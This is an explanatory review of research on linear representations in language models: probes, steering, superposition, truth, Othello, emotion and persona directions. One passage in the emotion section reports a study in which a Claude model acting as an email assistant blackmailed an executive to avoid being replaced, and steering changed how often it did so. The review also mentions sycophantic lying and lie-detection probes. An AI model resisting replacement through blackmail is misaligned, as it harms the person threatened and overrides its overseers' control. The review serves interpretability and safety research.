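# Linear Representations in Language Models: Abstract Properties, Unlabelled Features and Discourse Structure

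## What does it mean to say that a language model represents something as a direction?

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Present-day models are neural networks, which compute these probabilities by arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what the numbers represent, and researchers in a field called interpretability try to find out what that is. Much of their work rests on the idea that each list can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions, where many properties of the text match directions. For example, the point might lie further along one direction when the text is true, and further along another when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. The claim that models encode properties in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis.

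### How text becomes points in a space

The standard design for a language model is the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The embedding doesn't depend on context, so "bank" has the same one in a novel about a river as in a loan agreement. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare the embedding to a basic definition of the word, good enough for simple guesses such as "pie" after "apple".

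The rest of the network is a stack of blocks with two layers each. An attention layer carries information to a token from the tokens before it, so that "water", "mud" and "fish" earlier in the passage can tip "bank" towards the riverside. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately and passes its numbers through a large set of simple units called neurons. For the geometry, the important thing is how the layers deliver their results. A layer does not overwrite the token's list of numbers. It computes another list of the same length and adds it on, so that partway through the network the token's list is

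embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They think of it as a communication channel because all the layers pass information through it and it does no processing itself. After the last block, a matrix turns the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

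The list that a model holds for one token at one layer is an activation vector. With *d* entries it is a point in a *d*-dimensional activation space, and *d* runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. It would be convenient if each entry had a meaning of its own, but in the residual stream there is no reason to expect that. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and end up with a model that behaves identically although all the individual entries have changed. The arrangement of the points survives the rotation, so it makes more sense to look for meaning in directions, each of which is a fixed mixture of many entries. (The inside of an MLP is a different case. There each neuron applies a non-linear function to its own number, which gives the single entries a special standing.)

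Each layer also works with directions, because it starts with a linear projection of the residual stream, which measures the vector along certain directions and ignores the rest. An attention head, one of several units that run in parallel within an attention layer, often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions. *Talking Heads* found that in two language models, some layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read them from there.

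### From king and queen to a hypothesis

The idea is older than transformers. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took the word vectors from a neural network trained only to predict words in broadcast news, and found that pairs of words in the same relation tended to differ by about the same vector. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is very close to "queen". To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", one computes b − a + c and returns the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. On 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", this method got 39.6% right with their best vectors, while guessing from the vocabulary of about 82,000 words would get a small fraction of a percent.

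Later vectors seemed to do much better. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, derived word vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other, and reached 75% on a set of 19,544 analogy questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, then built BATS, a larger and better balanced test with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. The GloVe vectors they trained themselves scored 80.4% on the older test but 28.5% on BATS.

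Part of the explanation is that the older test relied heavily on a few relations. Countries and their capitals made up more than half of its questions about meaning, and capitals suit the method. With a second kind of word vector, computed directly from co-occurrence counts, Gladkova and colleagues got up to 79% on capitals but about zero on pairs like "life" and "lifeless" or "fox" and "den". Male and female pairs such as "actor" and "actress", the relation behind the famous example, were answered correctly at most a quarter of the time. The search also skips the three words in the question, which would otherwise be strong candidates for the answer. Popular accounts tend to leave this out, though it helps the method. The missing relations may still be present in the vectors, since the subtraction may simply fail to retrieve them. But a claim in 2014 that word vectors have linear structure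 would have been right about only some relations on some tests.

A second line of work came from deeper networks. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, trace it to Alain and Bengio, who showed in 2016 that simple linear classifiers could pick out things like cats and dogs from the inner layers of vision models, and did so better the deeper the layer. The hypothesis got its present form from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. On their definition, a representation is linear if each feature *i* has a direction W*ᵢ*, and if features present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on give the activation vector

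x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Only this last step, from features to vector, has to be linear. The computation that produces the feature strengths from the text can be arbitrarily complicated, and for something like truth it would have to be. The phrase caught on quickly. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers using it in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

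The word "feature" in this definition is itself hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three meanings. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as much a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that humans understand count, the definition excludes any that a protein-folding model may have learned but chemists have not yet discovered. They leaned towards the third meaning, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular. Most later work uses a looser definition, in which a feature is a property of the input that the model's activations encode.

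### Four statements in a plane

Suppose a model has only two numbers in each activation vector. Two true statements give the points (3, 1) and (2, 3), and two false ones give (−1, 1) and (0, 3). The true points average (2.5, 2) and the false points average (−0.5, 2). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives (3, 0), the difference in means. The second coordinate, which might track statement length, cancels because it takes the same values in both groups. A threshold at x = 1, halfway between the averages, separates the true points from the false ones. Subtracting (3, 0) from the true point (3, 1) moves it to (0, 1), on the false side of the threshold. In a real model, the vectors have thousands of entries and the direction involves many of them, but the operations are the same.

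A linear probe is a classifier, or a regression for quantities such as dates, trained to predict a property from a weighted sum of an activation vector's entries. In the example, weights of (1, 0) and a threshold of 1 are enough. Researchers restrict the probe to weighted sums because a more powerful classifier might learn the task from its labels even when the activations don't represent the answer explicitly. When a linear probe fails, however, the activations may still contain the information in another form.

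Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, to see whether the output changes as predicted. Subtracting (3, 0) was an instance. In the best-known real case, which Beckmann and Queloz retell, Anthropic researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its usual maximum, and the model answered a question about its physical form by declaring that it was the bridge. (They had found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that looks for features without human labels.)

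Activation patching runs the model on two different inputs and replaces part of the activation from one run with the corresponding part from the other. To patch truth in the example, we keep the second coordinate of the true point (3, 1) and take the first from the false point (0, 3). The result is (0, 1), the same point that steering produced, but here each number comes from an activation that the model produced. When the property does not lie along an axis, researchers rotate the space, make the swap and rotate back.

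Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions that formed a regular pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calculates that because neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, measuring one feature returns about 1.31 instead of 1 when it and one neighbour are both fully active. Such errors are tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

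Superposition would be useful in real models because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. How many features can fit in the space depends on how they are read out. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that the hypothesis usually combines: that activations are sums of feature directions, and that a linear readout can recover each feature from the sum. Suppose there are *m* possible features, of which at most *k* are active at a time. If the decoder may be non-linear, on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough. For a linear decoder, they prove that the requirement grows roughly with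 the square of *k*, and that about *k*² log *m* dimensions suffice. Doubling the number of simultaneously active features therefore roughly quadruples the space that linear readout needs. The total number of features matters much less because it enters only through a logarithm, so a space can hold exponentially more features than it has dimensions. This theorem establishes what is possible and leaves open how much of that capacity a trained model uses.

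In the four-point example, the probe's weights and the difference in means point the same way, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that they are different kinds of object. A small change to the example shows why. If we replace the second coordinate of every point with the sum of both coordinates, no information is lost, since a later layer could subtract the first coordinate again. The true points are now (3, 4) and (2, 5), the false ones are (−1, 0) and (0, 3), and a probe with weights (1, 0) still separates them at x = 1. But the difference in means is now (3, 3), which is 45° away from the probe's direction. Subtracting (3, 3) from (3, 4) changes only the truth of the statement. Subtracting (3, 0), which lies along the probe's direction and lowers its reading by the same amount, gives (0, 4). In the old coordinates, this also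 raises the second property from 1 to 4. A direction that works well for measuring a property can therefore alter other properties when used to change it. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one does not automatically support another.

### Strong, weak and testable forms

The claims also differ in scope. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished the weak claim that some or many of the features networks use are directions from the strong claim that all or the vast majority are. He thought the weak claim was well supported and the strong one much more speculative, because a long list of linear features is not evidence about the features missing from the list. Researchers have since found counterexamples to the claim that all features are directions. For instance, language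 models represent the days of the week on a circle.

The weak form has the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues point out that no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question was never among the "some". Each success also adds little, because a result for one feature in one model does not justify a conclusion about another feature or a later model. They propose replacing the general question with a local one. A claim that can be refuted has to specify the model, the layer and token, the feature, the dataset, and whether it concerns how a representation is formed or how it is used.

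A claim about formation concerns the path from the text to the activation vector. It holds if there are weights W and a constant *b* such that W × (activation) + *b* predicts the feature with an average error over the dataset of at most ε, a tolerance fixed in advance. A claim about use concerns the path from the activation vector to the output. The claim is that a specified intervention on the representation, such as steering or patching, produces the corresponding change in the model's behavior.

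For the four statements, the formation claim holds with ε = 0, since the probe makes no mistakes. If we add a fifth statement, a true one, at (−0.5, 2), it lies exactly halfway between the two false points, so no straight line can separate the true statements from the false ones. The best probe now gets one case in five wrong, so the claim holds at a tolerance of 0.2 but fails at 0.1, even though the model and layer are unchanged. The points alone also don't show whether the model uses the representation. If the next layer depended only on the second coordinate, moving (3, 1) to (0, 1) would leave the output unchanged. The model would then have a perfectly readable representation of truth that played no part in its answers, and a probe could not detect that it was unused.

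Each item on the list has caused confusion, and the feature is the least obvious one. Researchers probed a network trained on the board game Othello for black and white stones and got only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear code. When they probed instead for whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. Two studies may also use the same name for different features. "Gender" has meant the step from "king" to "queen" in one paper and the bias in sentences about nurses in another. As for layers, the best-known theoretical arguments for linearity concern the last one, while experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure around the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues complain that papers on middle layers cite the theory anyway.

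Their definition makes claims testable but much less general. A claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset can be false, but few people want to know only whether such a claim holds. Researchers care about a truth direction because they hope it will work on new sentences and perhaps in new models. Under the definition, that hope amounts to more local claims, and Lee and colleagues admit that nobody can yet explain why linearity appears for some combinations and not others. The tolerance is also a matter of choice, so two people can look at the same probe and disagree about whether the feature is linear. Still, the list is useful for checking any report of a newly discovered direction, and its most valuable item is the question of formation or use.

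### Which level of description a direction belongs to

Showing that a model uses a representation explains only part of how the model works. The neuroscientist David Marr described information-processing systems at three levels, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who recommend his scheme for neural networks, illustrate it with a cash register. The computational level describes what the register does, which is add numbers. The algorithmic level describes how it represents numbers and the steps it takes to get the result. For example, it might use decimal digits, adding the rightmost ones first and carrying whenever a sum reaches ten. The implementation level describes what carries out the steps, such as gears or silicon.

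At the computational level, we might say that a language model completes sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, we might say that it finds the subject, determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and picks the verb form to match. At the implementation level, we might say that particular neurons encode the subject's grammatical number.

An algorithmic account of a language model describes how the model represents information and what procedure it applies to those representations. A direction in activation space covers only the first part. Knowing that a cash register stores numbers as decimal digits is useful, because the format rules out some procedures and makes others easy. But the register could add column by column or count up one unit at a time, and the digits would look the same. To tell such procedures apart, we have to intervene on the intermediate steps and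 check that the result changes as it would under the proposed procedure. Causal abstraction formalises this test for neural networks.

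## Which abstract properties have been found as directions?

A property of a text is abstract when no single word marks it. For example, "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" are both false, but they share almost no words, and neither contains a word found only in false sentences. A direction for falsehood therefore has to pass a harder test than one for the word "cat". If researchers find it using sentences about cities, it should also work on sentences about numbers, on negated sentences, and perhaps in another language.

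Even then a good score can mislead, because the text sometimes gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, (not the Garg of the capacity theorem) proposes reading every probe score against two others. The floor is what ordinary classifiers achieve from a simple description of the input, such as counts of short letter sequences, with no language model involved. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The share of the gap that a probe closes is

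(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the simple description sets a floor of 80% and the ceiling is 100%, a probe that scores 90% closes half the gap, and one that scores 75% does worse than the description. Garg re-examined four well-known results this way, and some held up much better than others.

### The Othello board

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line, changing their colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a small transformer learned to continue lists of legal moves. The lists gave only the square of each move, not the state of the board, so working out a disc's current colour required tracking the flips. Non-linear probes could read the colours from the model's activations with high accuracy, but linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the model represented the board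 non-linearly.

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) overturned that conclusion. Its linear probes, mentioned earlier, were 99% accurate when trained to distinguish "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) from "theirs" instead of black from white.

Both results can be true of one model. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = 1. The four combinations of *m* and *t*, plotted in a plane, are the corners of a square. Black is at two opposite corners and white is at the other two, so no straight line separates them. A model that stores *m* and *t* as directions therefore contains the colour of every disc, but only a non-linear probe can read it.

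The relative code also suits the task because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. The accuracy of the paper's linear probes for "mine" and "yours" rose steadily with depth, from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth.

Some of this accuracy doesn't require tracking flips, since most discs on a board still have the colour they started with. Garg's baseline for Othello is a classifier that is given who placed each disc and when, but never simulates a flip. It gets 80% of squares right for black and white, compared with 74% for a linear probe in Garg's rerun. For "mine" and "theirs", the baseline gets 81%, but the linear probe reaches 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. So the linear representation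 includes the effect of the flips, which the model has to compute.

The model also uses this board. In the 2023 work, simple vector arithmetic on the represented squares could control the model's moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. It recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the models had learned similar board features.

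Othello is an unusually simple case because the moves completely determine the board. Whether a sentence is true depends on facts outside the text, so a direction for truth has to reflect what the model learned about the world in training.

### Truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote sets of simple true and false statements, using one template for each set. The sets covered cities and their countries, Spanish words and their meanings, and comparisons of numbers, and some had negated versions.

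Marks and Tegmark used patching to choose which activations to study. One prompt ended with the statement that Chicago is in Canada, followed by a request for "TRUE" or "FALSE". They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and copied activations from that run into the first run, one at a time. The copies that pushed the answer towards "TRUE" came from three places: the name of the city, the end of the statement including its full stop, and the end of the whole prompt. They took their activations from the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole statement but isn't yet producing an answer.

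In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish statements with more than 95% accuracy. This transfer matters more than any score within one dataset. Garg's baseline, a classifier that sees only the words, gets 97–99% on the number comparisons, so a high probe score there proves little. When the same classifier is trained on the number comparisons and tested on the Spanish statements, it gets 49%, which is no better than guessing.

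Transfer failed badly in some other cases. A probe trained on "x is larger than y" in the 13-billion-parameter model classified only 7% of the "smaller than" statements correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the probe had reliably picked up something other than truth. A probe that tracked whether the first number was larger would produce this result. Similarly, a probe trained on statements about cities may pick up how closely two names are associated, and "Paris" and "France" are also associated in the false statement "Paris is not in France". Marks and Tegmark therefore trained on statements together with their opposites so that these other properties would cancel out, and transfer improved.

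They also had to rule out that the probes were detecting likely text. Across the negated Spanish statements, the probability the 70-billion-parameter model gave a statement correlated at −0.89 with its truth, so a probe for likely text would mostly get these wrong. Probes they trained on likely and unlikely text scored worse than chance on some of the sets.

For the causal test, they added each probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false Spanish statement and measured how far the model's answer moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, logistic regression (a standard way to fit a linear probe) on the city statements gave a direction that scored 0.13. The difference in means from the same statements scored 0.77, although the two kinds of probe classified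 the Spanish statements about equally well. Yao and colleagues describe the same problem, that a direction that works well for measuring a property may work poorly for changing it.

This evidence is a little weaker because the difference in means between likely and unlikely text, which had nothing to do with truth, scored 0.70 on the same test. Truth and likelihood nearly coincide in the plain Spanish statements, so this intervention can't fully separate them. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

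### How far a truth direction carries

Later work has mostly tested how well the truth direction generalizes, with surprisingly varied results. Negation was the first obstacle, and Bürger and colleagues dealt with it in 2024 by using two dimensions instead of one. Their classifier reached 94% on clear-cut truths and lies using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, according to the overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that in medical question answering, a change of register left the truth direction largely intact, but negation and a switch to a different collection of texts caused failures.

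*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports more negative results. Across seven datasets, the best directions for different tasks were largely at right angles. Probes restricted to a few entries of the activation vector used almost entirely different entries for each task. Training on a mixture of tasks didn't fix the problem, and no weighted sum of other tasks' directions could recover the best direction for a new task.

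At the other extreme, *Rift* (2026) reports that a lie detector transferred perfectly between geography, science and history. But it used only 12 facts per topic in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and detection was nearly perfect at every layer, so the test was probably too easy to show whether lie detectors generally transfer between topics.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) made the most useful attempt to reconcile these results. They built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others.

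Two kinds of lying did not fit the pattern. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored about 0.55 on both. For the first kind, sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. For the second kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on this second kind scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, which means it had largely learned to track whether the model was doing as expected.

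A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside domain-specific ones, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of both. To support this, they show that after removing the general directions from the activations, they could still find directions that classified one domain accurately but were nearly useless on the others.

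The seven-dataset result came from a different test, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. The joint probe was trained on examples from every domain on which it was scored. The pessimistic result comes from testing on a new task with only the directions found for other tasks. Anyone who wants to detect a kind of lie for which no examples have been collected faces the same problem. The right angles may also be less informative than they seem. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary angle between two probes predicted transfer only moderately (R² = 0.56, where 1 is perfect prediction). Their activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably along fewer than 100, and the other dimensions add noise to the angle. When they weighted each direction by how much the activations vary along it, the R² rose to 0.98.

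Two further findings limit the usefulness of a general truth direction. Steering along the domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one made it slightly worse. The general direction may therefore be readable even if it contributes little to producing true answers. The geometry also depends on training. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

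### Place and time

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark asked whether Llama-2 represents where places are and when things happened. They ran each name through the model, took the activation vector at its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from that vector. They scored the probe by R², the share of the variation in the true values that it accounts for. A probe that always guesses the average location gets 0.

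This looks like a strong test of knowledge, since a map is not written in a name. But names carry hints. An ending like "-grad" points to eastern Europe, and some of the entries spelled out the state. Garg calculated how well one can do from letter sequences alone:

| What the probe predicts | Spelling alone | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
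| Location of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Dates of entertainment titles | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The claim holds for the world and the US, where the probes close between 63% and 77% of the gap above the spelling baseline. The activations therefore contain a good deal of geographic information that the names do not. The evidence does not support the claim for New York City, where the 70-billion-parameter model scores no better than one can get from borough names and numbers in the text. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might be forming a map of the city, since this model did better than smaller ones, but a larger model may simply use those cues better. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out a whole borough,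 the probes did only slightly better than chance on it.

The entertainment result is the strongest of the date results. Its baseline is low, possibly because each creator's works are all in either the training set or the test set, which prevents a classifier from matching a new title to an artist in its training data.

### Grammar across languages

Grammatical properties such as plural number are abstract in a modest way within one language, where an ending often gives them away. Lee and colleagues list an influential result from 2024, in which Kiho Park and colleagues found directions in the last layer of Llama-2-7B for gender, plural number and other changes of word form, and for translation from one language to another. They did not find one for the relation of a part to its whole. (Other researchers looked in vain for a direction that leads from a company to its CEO.)

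Park and colleagues also reported that the directions for independent properties are at right angles, under a suitable definition of angle. For example, one can translate a word from English to French without changing its gender, so the directions for language and gender should be at right angles. This evidence is now somewhat less convincing, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles.

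Comparing languages is a better test, because they mark the same grammatical concept differently. The plural ending of "dogs", for example, has nothing in common with that of the Italian "cani". In 2025, Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues studied number, gender and tense across many languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Using sparse autoencoders, which find directions without labels, they found many directions that responded to the same grammatical concept in different languages. When they removed only these shared directions, the accuracy of classifiers for the grammatical concepts fell to near chance across languages. They could also change the grammar of the models' translations by changing the shared directions.

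### Sentiment and emotion

Sentiment, or how positive or negative a text is, was among the first abstract properties for which researchers measured how much removing a direction hurts a model's performance. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that one direction captures most of sentiment across a range of models and tasks. When they removed the variation along that direction, a model classifying sentences from movie reviews lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. If guessing gives 50% accuracy, a loss of that size would lower a model's accuracy from 90% to about 60%.

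Removing the sentiment direction only at commas caused a 36% drop in performance. A comma has no sentiment, so the model must be storing a summary of the preceding words there. Marks and Tegmark found truth represented at the full stop, apparently for the same reason. This also helps explain how a direction can be abstract, since a token can carry information that it doesn't itself express.

Later work studied many separate emotions instead of a single scale. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories on 100 topics about a character who feels it. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. This is a difference in means,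 with the other emotions as the comparison group. They then removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

The resulting directions responded to situations that evoke an emotion without naming it, such as the death of a dog. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking some Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000. In the later layers, activation along the "terrified" direction rose with the dose, although the user sounds happy in both versions.

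Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering changed which activities a model chose. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens that describe an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

They then gave the model the role of a company's email assistant, in which it learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early snapshot of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a vector in the "desperate" direction, 5% as long as the typical activation vector, raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to zero.

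Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but stronger steering brought the rate back down, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and gave up its leverage. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. So a direction may represent one emotion quite well even though its effect on a complicated decision is not linear.

The arrangement of the 171 vectors also resembles human judgments. The axis along which they vary most runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlates with human ratings at 0.81. Another axis roughly tracks intensity. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) derived emotion vectors from 211,225 labelled texts and found them arranged in a circle on the same two dimensions. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that much simpler word vectors might show this arrangement too, so the steering results are better evidence that the model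 uses these directions.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that these emotion vectors track whichever emotion matters for the present phrase, rather than the mood of a character or of the model itself. A second set, nearly at right angles to the first, tracks the emotion of the other speaker in a dialogue. Neither set is specific to the user or the assistant.

They also tried to train a probe for a character's lasting emotional state, using dialogues in which the character hides the emotion or talks about something else. It distinguished 15 emotions with 39–83% accuracy, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most strongly had little emotional content. It had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues, which the accuracy figures alone would not have revealed. As Sofroniew and colleagues note, none of the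 work shows that the model feels anything.

### Personas

A chatbot's usual manner is one of many characters that the underlying model can write. Researchers use the same subtraction to find directions for single character traits. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) builds an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from pairs of altruistic and non-altruistic responses. It has a second model rate how altruistic each response is, discards pairs without a clear contrast, and averages the differences in activation across the remaining pairs.

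*The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps whole characters to points in activation space by having models answer a set of questions in 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost". The points varied along few dimensions. The main one was how close a role is to the model's default manner, with roles like "consultant" near the default end. The study computes a direction for this by subtracting the average over all roles from the average for the default assistant, a method that other researchers can use in any model. In Qwen 3 32B, the traits "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the assistant's end, and "enigmatic" and "subversive" lie towards the other.

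Training a model to be an assistant seems to build on an existing distinction between kinds of people in the text, rather than create this direction from scratch. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers took the direction from finished chatbots and added it to the corresponding base models, which have had no such training. The base models then produced more helpful human characters and more agreeable traits.

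The evidence for directions that represent the user's traits is weaker. In a 2024 study, linear probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94–98% accuracy. Garg's classifier, which uses only the text, reaches 92–98% on the same conversations. Language models wrote these conversations under instructions to reveal the trait being predicted. Llama-2-Chat may well represent these traits, but we can't tell from these accuracies whether it does.

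### Reasoning and recall

Several researchers have proposed that one direction separates problems a model solves by reasoning from those it answers from memory. One training method uses such a direction as a fixed guide while improving the model's reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to practice problems. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether the direction stays fixed.

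The test used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, with 200 mathematics problems as the reasoning group and 200 trivia questions as the recall group. A single direction separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy, the same as a probe that could use all 1,024 dimensions. Nabi then repeated the analysis on a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. A single direction still separated the groups almost perfectly, but it was a different direction. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45 across the layers (an angle of about 63°) and fell as low as 0.17 in the middle of the network.

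Two random directions in a space this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so most layers kept a clear trace of the old direction. Part of the apparent rotation may arise because different directions can sort the examples almost perfectly. Even within the original model, the difference in means and the probe's direction both did so at one of the middle layers, although the cosine between them was only about 0.73.

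It is also unclear whether the direction concerns reasoning at all. Nabi's first comparison was seriously flawed because the mathematics problems were longer than the trivia questions, and length alone separated them with about 96.5% accuracy. After Nabi matched the lengths, that figure fell to 65%, but a classifier that used only the words still reached 96%, because mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary. Separating reasoning from topic would require questions on the same subject that differ only in whether the model can answer them from memory.

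## How are features found when nobody has labelled them?

Researchers found almost every direction described so far by choosing a concept, such as truth, latitude or desperation, and collecting examples of it. As *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, this method only finds concepts that researchers already had in mind and could define well enough to label. Any mistakes in their labels also affect the directions it finds.

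"Found without labels" usually means that nobody specified in advance what to look for, even if the resulting feature has an ordinary name, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. It can also mean that the feature has no adequate human name. Researchers have found many features with ordinary names, but it is unclear whether any nameless ones exist.

### Truth without an answer key

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search, a method for finding out what a model knows even when people can't check the answer. Instead of labels, the method uses the logical rule that either a statement or its negation is true, but not both.

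They write out a yes–no question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and take the model's activation vector for each version. The two vectors differ in an uninteresting way, because the texts end in different words. To remove that difference, they subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and likewise for "No". They then train a linear probe that turns each vector into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all questions of

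(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, but then the confidence term, on the right, would be 0.25. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the total loss is only 0.01. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever direction gave the higher accuracy.

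Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes trained without labels had an accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time. Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This didn't mislead most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations still contained the right answers when the model's output got worse.

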